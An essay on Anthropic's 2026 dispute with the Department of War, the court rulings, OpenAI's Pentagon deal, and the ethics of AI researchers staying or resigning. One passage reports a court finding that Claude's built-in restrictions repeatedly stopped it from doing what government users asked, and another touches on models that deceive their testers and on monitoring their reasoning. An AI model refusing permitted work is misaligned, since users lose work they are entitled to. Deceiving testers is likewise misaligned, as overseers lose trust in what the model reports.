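US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the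 military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them, but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to all the department's AI suppliers, in a memo section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into the suppliers' contracts.

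Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different kinds of reasons for refusing to support mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He did not think legality was a sufficient safeguard, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, was mainly practical. He thought they might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI was "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He had offered to help the department improve it.

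Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and told him the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. He replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

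### Retaliation and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied the designation to an American company.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, calling them "broad punitive measures", as Fortune (2026) reported. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The evidence she cited included an email that Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, sent him on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed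 the designation. Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here", which she found hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as an unacceptable threat.

The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation under the second law. This shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts, but the company could still work for other agencies and defence contractors could still use Claude in their other work, according to MeriTalk. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for it. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also thought the department had acted because Anthropic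 refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

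Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic was right to refuse. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, and a company's bad decision does not justify punishing it illegally.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI reached a deal with the department to supply AI for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. Two are also Anthropic's: no mass domestic surveillance and no directing autonomous weapons. The third is no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores.

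The contract nevertheless allows the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", almost the same phrase that Anthropic had rejected. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes many of those rules itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so the department could not escape the limits by changing them. The wording OpenAI published gives a date for one directive on autonomous weapons, but contains no general promise that later rule changes won't apply.

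OpenAI has a better argument about enforcement. Its models run only in the cloud, where the company operates its own safety filters, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearance monitor the work. OpenAI says a weapon would need a copy of the model on the device itself to run on it. Anthropic's two restrictions were only terms in a contract, and the company could not see how the military was using Claude. A weaker promise might protect people better than a stronger one if the company can check that it is kept.

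On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with data bought from commercial suppliers. The ban covers the example Amodei had emphasised, but the word "deliberate" excludes unintended surveillance. He had also warned the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

It is therefore hard to say whether OpenAI gave in. If its safeguards work, it obtained much of what Anthropic wanted without a dispute, but otherwise it sold the department what Anthropic had refused to sell. Hvylya, citing *The Atlantic*, reports that Altman was already negotiating the deal when he said publicly that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would not allow its models in autonomous weapons. The statement was consistent with the deal he signed, but the negotiations gave the department another supplier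 while it was threatening Anthropic. OpenAI did tell the government that it opposed the designation, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

### The staff letter

Employees of Google and OpenAI saw that the department could play the companies off against one another. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand. The Decoder reported that more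 than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had voiced support for Anthropic's position.

The letter addressed the replaceability argument. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic with replacement only because he expected other companies to accept his terms. If Google and OpenAI had also refused, he would have had to back down, rely on weaker suppliers or threaten all three companies at once.

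But the signatories threatened no action if their leaders ignored them. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, and far more people had joined the Maven protest. Some employees of both companies went further and filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit, and at least one senior OpenAI manager resigned over the Pentagon deal, according to Fortune (2026).

### Could the companies have refused?

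Anthropic's refusal shows that a leading AI company could say no to the Pentagon, but companies with less money or a product that is easier to replace might not have been able to. Whether a company had a choice depends on what it would have lost, so the table compares the sums at stake with each company's revenue.

| Decision | Money at stake | Company's yearly revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
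| Google leaves Maven, 2018 | $15 million at first, possibly $250 million a year later | $111 billion | 0.01–0.2% |
| Google withdraws from the cloud contract, 2018 | Up to $1 billion a year | $111 billion | Up to 0.9% |
| Google keeps its weapons pledge in 2025 and forgoes the July agreement | Up to $100 million a year | $350 billion | Up to 0.03% |
| Anthropic loses its Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Up to $100 million a year | $14 billion | Up to 0.7% |
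| Anthropic also loses contractors and other customers, 2026 | "Multiple billions" | $14 billion | At least 14% |

The Maven estimates come from internal emails that The Intercept reported in 2018. The table uses Google's revenue in the last full year before each decision and Anthropic's annualized revenue in February 2026. Anthropic was growing fast, so its possible losses were a smaller share of what it would earn over the whole year.

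Google could plainly afford to refuse military contracts in 2018, and could afford it more easily in 2025. It did have reasons to accept them, since one contract may lead to others and goodwill in Washington was useful while the government was suing it under antitrust law. But nothing made public suggests that anyone had threatened Google when it dropped its pledge. Hassabis and Manyika argued that the new policy was better, not that they had no choice, so their justification has to succeed on its merits.

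Anthropic faced a much larger threat. Lin's order records that more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with fears and doubts about the government's actions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that businesses would "put pencils down" on projects with Anthropic, which he called a "nightmare situation". Anthropic's share prospectus still warned in October that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

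Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business but survived, and went public in November at a very high valuation. This is good evidence that it could afford that loss, but weaker evidence that it could have survived the full punishment, since Lin suspended the wider ban after four weeks. Showing that it could have would require knowing how many customers cancelled or delayed purchases during those weeks, how many came back after the injunction, and whether investors had begun to withdraw.

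Judging the decision requires evidence from before the outcome was known. The company's forecasts, its directors' discussions and its lawyers' advice would show what Amodei, on 26 February, expected to lose by refusing. He knew that Hegseth might cut Anthropic off from military contractors, and he could not be certain that a court would help. He may have expected the company to survive anyway, or he may have feared that it would not and been willing to risk it for two restrictions.

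OpenAI's position was somewhere between the other two. It was losing money, and by the time it announced its deal, what had happened to Anthropic was widely known. Fear of the same treatment would partly excuse signing, but OpenAI has not said that it was afraid. Its own account implies that it was free to refuse. It says it wanted the military to have good AI and hoped to calm the dispute, and it had earlier stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

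Bargaining power also affected the consequences of refusing. In April, while the two sides were in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it, according to news reports. A government that wants a company's next product has a reason not to destroy the company, but a small supplier with an ordinary product might have had no such protection.

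### Principle, reputation or a narrow refusal

Anthropic's refusal, which looks principled, also brought the company some benefits. On 28 February Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app on Apple's US rankings, according to LightSource, and employees of competing companies publicly sided with Anthropic.

The economist Robert Frank argued in "Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive in a Competitive Environment?" (1996) that principled firms can profit from their principles. Some customers will pay more to buy from them, other businesses trust them in situations that no contract can fully cover, and good employees may work for them for less. Frank asked students at Cornell University how much more they would want to be paid to write advertisements for Camel cigarettes than for the American Cancer Society. Their answers averaged about $24,000 a year.

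Frank's argument is compatible with the principles being sincere. Firms gain when others believe they will behave well even where cheating would be profitable. That belief is difficult to keep up without behaving well, because a cynic who breaks promises whenever he thinks nobody is looking will sometimes be wrong. So a company can benefit from a refusal it made for moral reasons, just as the baker Ana may attract customers by giving bread to a shelter she cares about.

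Anthropic's private conduct is better evidence of its motives than what it gained from the dispute. The department accused it of using the negotiations for publicity. But Amodei had defended the same two restrictions in emails since December, before the dispute became news, and they had been part of Anthropic's terms with the department from the start. He also had little reason to expect a rush of free downloads to make up for billions of dollars in lost business.

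However, the refusal was narrow. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, and Amodei wrote proudly of Claude's use in intelligence, operational planning and cyber operations. When the department complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection to it. His ban on mass surveillance covers Americans, but he supports lawful intelligence work against foreigners. The Maven protesters of 2018 would have refused much of what Anthropic was willing to sell in 2026.

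This limits how much credit Anthropic deserves as a critic of military AI, but it does not make its refusal insincere. A doctor who assists at most operations and refuses one may be acting on principle, and her colleagues have more reason to listen to her because she does not refuse everything.

The timing raises a question about Anthropic's consistency. On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, having argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. Two days later, it refused the Pentagon on its own, although Hegseth had told Amodei that competitors would take its place. Amodei might answer that helping to spy on fellow citizens is wrong in itself, whereas training a risky model is wrong only if it makes a catastrophe more likely. That distinction is reasonable, but it fits surveillance better than autonomous weapons,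 where his objection also concerned risk. At the least, Anthropic's leaders cannot answer demands for restraint only by pointing to willing competitors, since they did not accept that argument from Hegseth that week.

### Who answers for an old pledge

DeepMind's founders and Google's protesters each won a promise from a company they did not control. Suppose Ana sells her bakery on condition that the buyer keeps sending bread to a shelter, and two years later he stops. The buyer broke the promise, but Ana chose him and agreed to the terms. If she could have put the condition in the sale contract but accepted a verbal promise instead, she is partly responsible for how easily he could drop it.

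DeepMind's founders were in a similar position in 2014. Their request for the condition shows that they saw the danger of military use, but they gave up the power to enforce it when they sold the company. On the tracing view, they therefore bear some responsibility for what Google was later able to do. How much depends on whether they could have obtained stronger terms, such as a veto for an independent board, and on whether DeepMind could have continued without Google's money and computers. Their long campaign for more independence counts in their favour, since it was an attempt to repair this weakness.

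Founders who later leave have less power to make the company keep its promises. Mustafa Suleyman was no longer at Google when it deleted the pledge, so he could do little more than object in public. Hassabis had stayed and publicly defended the decision by putting his name to Google's explanation, so he cannot blame the company for it.

Google's own pledge is a simpler case, because the company still exists and Pichai was chief executive both when it published the pledge and when it deleted it. Even if he had left, his successor would have inherited the pledge along with the trust and recruits it had brought Google, and would have had to keep or openly withdraw it.

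### The case for dropping the pledge

Google's defenders can argue that it did not drift. It changed its policy on a known date, and named executives publicly explained why. Google had never been pacifist, and it adopted the weapons pledge during a staff revolt. By 2025 Russia had invaded Ukraine, armies were using AI on the battlefield, and the technology was far more capable than in 2018. If democracies need AI to defend themselves, a good company might conclude that its old promise now did harm. More accurate weapons may also kill fewer civilians. On this view, Google kept its purpose of benefiting people and corrected a mistake about how to do so.

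Defenders can add that technology executives should not decide how a democracy fights. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that such decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. Amodei agrees that the military, not a private company, should make military decisions.

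This second argument is weaker than it looks. The government can decide how to fight without being entitled to every company's help, just as it can decide to build a prison without being able to compel a particular architect to design it. The argument is stronger when a supplier is hard to replace, because its refusal then comes closer to a veto. Google had no such power in 2018, as Maven's survival showed. Elected representatives also had not decided these questions. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted by ASIS International, thought Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had passed rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

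The argument about defending democracies is better, and it may justify giving up a complete ban on weapons. But it would also have supported a smaller change. Google could have allowed work on weapons for democratic governments, required human control over decisions to kill, and kept the rest of its list. Google also deleted its promise not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms, and the war in Ukraine does not explain why a democracy would need such technology.

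## Researchers who left and researchers who stayed: what employees answer for

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the AI industry. He had joined the company that spring, too late to have had any part in withdrawing the promise to pause or accepting Gulf money. But he had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Executives who decide to build a more powerful model need researchers like him to do the work.

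### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. If he is right, some of OpenAI's researchers might plead ignorance, but Anthropic's would have to justify their work.

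He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, according to Axios' *Scoop*, but he kept a financial tie to the industry through his shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would, since "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He did not report any specific wrongdoing, so outsiders should treat his resignation as a well-placed person's forecast.

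Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the post reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senior colleagues who were staying agreed with much of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track to".

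Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

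The writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, his article, treats an admission of risk as a threat, which is unfair to Hubinger, whose job is to reduce the risk. But honesty about a risk does not by itself justify taking it. A builder who tells the neighbours that his crane has a one in ten chance of falling on their homes still has to explain why he is operating it. Hubinger's job is closer to repairing the crane than to operating it, and much of his defence depends on that difference.

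Coxon made some suggestions about what people should do, although Forlini (2026) complained that he made none. In passages quoted in Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he welcomed the prospect of agreements between American companies to slow down, and said that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Only governments and companies could do most of this, but he also asked individual researchers to "call for different conditions" rather than put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

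### Those who left earlier

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026, shortly before the company withdrew its promise to pause. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes his farewell letter, in which he wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", a difficulty he had seen in himself and in the company. He also wrote that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises, a warning Gizmodo found vague. The letter is evidence that a senior employee felt under pressure, but it is little help to outsiders judging any particular decision.

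Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same month because the company was testing advertisements in ChatGPT, according to City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?*. Users had told the chatbot things about their health, relationships and money that they might never have typed into a search engine. OpenAI promised to label advertisements clearly and to keep private conversations from advertisers. Of these resignations, Hitzig's comes closest to a charge of mission drift, because she objected to a particular commercial step and to what it might do to users.

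Two earlier departures from OpenAI set the pattern. Jan Leike, who helped lead its team for keeping very advanced AI under human control, resigned in May 2024. He wrote in a post that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. His post drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's letter about one million. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's reached far more people largely because the American public had turned against AI data centres by then. A researcher deciding whether to resign cannot know how many people will listen, so audience size is a poor test of whether the decision was right.

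Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024. Like other departing staff, he had to sign an agreement not to criticize the company or risk losing the shares he had earned. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that the agreements also barred people from admitting the agreements existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after a public outcry, and he kept his shares.

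The secrecy made the agreements worse, because recruits who saw that former staff were not complaining might reasonably have concluded there was little to complain about. It would be harsh to blame someone much for signing when refusal could cost her years of earnings. The managers and lawyers were not under that threat when they wrote the agreements, and they share responsibility for the silence that followed.

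Anthropic also had secret agreements of this kind, which it has since dropped. In a reply on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, an online thread by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, the company denied that it was playing "games with AI safety using legal contracts". It also mentioned an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its safety policy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explains why he is about to join the company. He thinks the agreements were wrong and that a statement about them on Anthropic's behalf was misleading until its author clarified it.

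### Reasons for joining and staying

Carlsmith is a philosopher who had spent almost seven years studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. In his essay, he concedes almost everything Coxon later said. He puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic might cause or help to cause the disaster. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. The best plan he knows of for controlling superintelligence amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem.

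He gives two main reasons for joining anyway. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can share evidence of danger and support regulation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks he could rightly work there even if the company did more harm than good. Employees normally strengthen whatever their employer is doing, which is a reason to avoid harmful companies, but a particular job may counteract the harm.

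The second argument is more important because it doesn't require settling whether the world would be better without Anthropic, but it covers fewer people. A researcher who studies how models deceive their testers can use it, but one who makes the next model larger would need the first argument, or would have to claim that her presence changes what the company does.

Carlsmith says that if he couldn't write publicly as he wants, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. If he decides that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and go. Readers asked why he was willing to accept shares when his judgement about Claude might one day cost the company money. An Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their stake to charity replied that money never seemed to affect what they argued for at work. Another reader answered that people often fail to notice what influences them. The employee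 also thought that living among AI researchers in Berkeley or San Francisco distorts people's judgement far more than shares do, but even if that is true, shares are still a source of bias.

Another employee, who joined Anthropic in 2021, wrote down in advance what would justify quitting. The published examples include a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing, without a good replacement, the trust that elects most of the board. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

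Lines like these are a sensible precaution against gradual drift, in which no single step may seem bad enough to quit over. But a company can avoid crossing them by revising its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it followed the policy's own procedure to remove the promise to pause. A critic asked the employee what could count as a violation if the company can rewrite the rules once they become too burdensome. A firmer line would describe the conduct itself, such as training a model of a stated level of danger without stated safeguards, so that later edits to the policy could not change it.

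In a guide last substantially updated in August 2024, 80,000 Hours recommends some work on safety research, security and company policy, even at companies that may be making the world more dangerous. It advises people to avoid building more powerful models, and also most jobs in sales, marketing and operations, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about them. Hubinger's job fits this advice, but either of Coxon's would have fit only if he had that much trust in the company's leaders.

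80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that someone else would do the work, because an applicant who gets an offer is probably better than the next candidate and so will do more harm if the work is harmful. Its guide also advises people to keep savings and friends outside the company and to "be ready to quit". The guide discloses a conflict of interest, since a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

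### The charge of motivated reasoning

Shortly before Coxon resigned, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *What just happened?* (2026) that safety researchers had been deceiving themselves for a decade. He claims that much of what they called safety work made AI more powerful. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model produce more of what they prefer. Researchers concerned about safety developed it at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, partly as a step towards better ways of supervising AI. The technique also turned erratic text generators into chatbots that people would pay for.

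Another example is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that could browse the internet. One argument for treating it as safety work was that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. That argument helped attract several researchers who cared about safety, and the system became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

Ngo argues that people who regularly bring about the opposite of what they say they want should not be trusted with power, though he does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. Nobody can check what would have happened if a researcher had turned down a job, so an ambitious person can usually find a reason why the world needed her to take it. Ngo includes himself, and says that the pull of money, prestige or power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

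He proposes that researchers distrust these arguments as they would an investor who says the market is a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. In his view, they should choose as though choosing for many people in similar positions. They should also say publicly which beliefs their decision depends on, and later either admit that those beliefs were wrong or explain why they no longer matter. They should sometimes be willing to give up money, prestige or power.

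Jan Kulveit, who runs a small research group in Prague, replied that hardly anyone gets credit for restraint. In 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts, and chose not to publish them. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit pointed out that people admire Kokotajlo for the way he left OpenAI but would probably never have heard of a more far-sighted Kokotajlo who refused to join. He also doubted that most people can keep turning down rewards without their beliefs slowly shifting to permit what they want. Ngo answered that he was mainly trying to influence a few potential leaders, whose example would make restraint easier for others.

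Samuel Marks gave the fullest defence of staying. He accepted that he was following much the same policy as the researchers Ngo criticised, and agreed that he should stop if their work had made things worse, but he was not convinced that it had. Today's models seldom try to do serious damage, and they write out much of their reasoning in plain language, which makes them easier to monitor. Marks thought this was partly due to earlier safety work, while Ngo put most of it down to luck.

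Marks also conceded that speeding up one's favourite AI company was very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and that it was plausible that some safety researchers should leave for independent organisations. He judged his own work partly by whether he would be glad for every AI company to know about it. Most of it did well by that test, but he admitted that he was publishing less than before, sometimes because the results were commercially valuable, and that this might be a bad sign.

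Ngo has shown that these researchers had strong motives to believe what suited them. Like Greg Brockman's hope of a billion dollars, those motives do not make their beliefs false, but they give outsiders less reason to rely on the researchers' confidence. Marks's test is useful because it gives other people something to check.

### George the chemist

Ngo's rules would make sense to someone who cares only about results. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that judging actions only by their results leaves something out. He imagined George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would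 pursue the research more zealously.

If only consequences count, George should take the job, because the weapons would develop more slowly and his family would have an income. Williams disagreed. The calculation treats George's opposition to these weapons as one more preference to add up, although it is part of what his life is about. It also makes him as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. Williams called this negative responsibility, and thought it alienated people from their own actions and so undermined their integrity.

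One objection is that by refusing, George would keep his conscience clean at the expense of anyone the keener chemist's weapons might kill. The objection is stronger when refusing would certainly cost lives, and Williams did not think integrity should always come first. In another of his examples, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought Jim probably should.

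Integrity does not require every worried researcher to resign. Coxon could no longer stand behind the work of training frontier models, so he stopped doing it. Hubinger's deepest commitment may be to making AI safe, and he may be acting on it more fully at Anthropic than he could anywhere else. Williams's point does count against a researcher who thinks her work is wrong, does it anyway because she expects a colleague would do it worse, and regards her opinion of it as a private matter. Even if she is right about the colleague, she loses something real, because her work no longer expresses anything she believes in.

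### Exit, voice and loyalty

An employee who thinks her company is going wrong can also try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman compared the options in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how people respond when an organisation gets worse. Exit means leaving and voice means complaining. Loyalty makes people put off leaving, which gives their complaints time to work. Managers listen more to people who might leave, so someone who would never resign has little influence when she complains.

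But leaving can also weaken protest from within. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them, because the customers who cared most switched to lorries and stopped complaining. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had left by early 2021, and Leike and Kokotajlo left in 2024. After each departure, fewer people remained to object to the next change.

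Hirschman also saw that leaving an organisation does not always free people from what it does. An official who resigns over a war, for example, still belongs to the country that is fighting it. If Hubinger's estimate is right, Coxon is in as much danger outside Anthropic as he was inside. This can be a good reason to stay and argue, but it gets stronger as the organisation gets worse, so someone who relies on it may never find the right time to leave.

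Hirschman described how colleagues gave officials who doubted the Vietnam War a recognised role as critics. The doubters could feel that they had done their duty by speaking, and everyone else could predict what they would say and ignore it. An AI company might treat its safety researchers the same way, letting them publish alarming estimates while training continues on schedule. Employees could check for this by counting how often an objection has delayed a model or changed how the company built it. Marks says Anthropic's leaders have generally responded to good arguments, but adds that if they have fooled him, they would probably fool a newcomer too.

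Some writers suggest a middle course, in which employees refuse harmful tasks and let the company decide whether to dismiss them. They think dismissing someone for acting on conscience would embarrass the company. Others expect the company to move the objector to harmless work and wait for an unrelated mistake to justify dismissing her. A refusal is also harder for outsiders to verify than a resignation. Still, a researcher who moves at her own request from training models to testing them has at least stopped doing the work she objects to, and her colleagues will know why.

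### Measuring complicity

People who stay may be complicit in what their employer does even if they disapprove of it. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin examined this problem in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their main cases is the refugee camps set up after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Aid workers fed and treated people there, knowing that some of those responsible for the killing controlled the camps and were using the aid to regroup.

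Lepora and Goodin count a person as complicit even if she does not want the wrong to happen, and even if she did not know that she was contributing to it but should have. Her contribution counts even if it proves unnecessary, as long as it could have been essential had events gone differently. An employee whom the company could replace is therefore not cleared. Her blame depends on four factors:

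- **Responsibility (RF):** how freely she acted, and how much she knew or should have known.
- **Badness (BF):** how bad the main wrong is.
- **Contribution (CF):** how much she contributed, which depends on such things as how central her part was and whether anyone could reverse it.
- **Shared purpose (SP):** how far she shares the wrongdoer's aims.

They combine the factors as follows:

$$\text{blame} = (RF \times BF \times CF) + (RF \times SP)$$

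Responsibility appears in both terms, so someone who bears no responsibility is not to blame. Shared purpose is a separate term because a person can be complicit without it.

Suppose that Clara trains frontier models and Tom tests them for danger. Their company is imposing a risk of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it, and each may be contributing to that wrong. The scores in the table are invented. Responsibility and contribution are scored from 0 to 1, and badness and shared purpose from 0 to 10.

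| Employee and assumption | RF | BF | CF | SP | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara trains the models | 0.9 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Tom tests them and reports what he finds | 0.9 | 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Tom must approve each release, and approves a dangerous one | 0.9 | 8 | 0.6 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Clara would have to leave the country if she resigned | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Clara wants the company to win whatever the risk | 0.9 | 8 | 0.5 | 3 | 6.3 |

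Under the first assumptions, Clara is five times as blameworthy as Tom, entirely because she contributes more. But job titles are a poor guide to how much someone contributes. If the company cannot release a model without Tom's approval and he wrongly gives it, he is more blameworthy than Clara. A safety team whose reports reassure customers and regulators may also contribute more than its members want to believe.

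As long as neither shares the company's purpose, the badness score multiplies both results equally, so it does not affect which of them is more to blame. It does affect whether either is to blame at all. If Anthropic is right that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier, running the risk may not be wrong, in which case both scores fall to zero. Coxon and Hubinger largely agree on how dangerous the technology is and disagree mainly about whether Anthropic is right on this point.

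Hubinger, Marks and Carlsmith would get a high responsibility score because they have shown that they understand the danger, while a colleague who never thought about it might get a lower one. That would reward people for not thinking. Lepora and Goodin avoid this by counting what people should have known, and by late 2026 few AI researchers could say that nobody had warned them.

The formula also leaves out the good that people do. Lepora and Goodin weigh that separately, because they think it can sometimes be right to be complicit, as it may have been for doctors in the Rwandan camps. If Tom's tests have twice stopped the company from releasing a dangerous model, he may be right to stay even though his score is above zero. He has much less good to weigh against his complicity if the company has never acted on anything he found.

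### Pay, visas, seniority and inside knowledge

High pay makes it expensive to leave an AI company, but it doesn't make leaving hard in the way poverty would. George needed a wage to support his children. A researcher with large savings and other job offers risks moving from great comfort to ordinary comfort, so it is fair to ask more of her than of him. 80,000 Hours says that some well-paid staff still feel unable to leave, and stay longer than they think they should. If they took on a mortgage that only an AI company's salary could cover, they are partly responsible for being trapped, because their responsibility traces back to that earlier choice.

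A visa can be a better excuse for staying. Someone working in the United States on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A spouse and children may have to leave too. It would be harsh to demand that she resign at once, but she can look for a new sponsor while still employed, ask for other duties, and avoid volunteering for the next training run.

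Senior staff usually have more savings than junior staff, and they have more influence. If Marks is right that they are also the most worried, the people best able to slow a company down also best understand why it should slow down. A new researcher who complains to her manager may have done all that anyone could expect of her. Hubinger deserves credit for stating his estimate in public, but people can reasonably expect more of him, such as saying what he has told Anthropic's board and what result would persuade him to stop.

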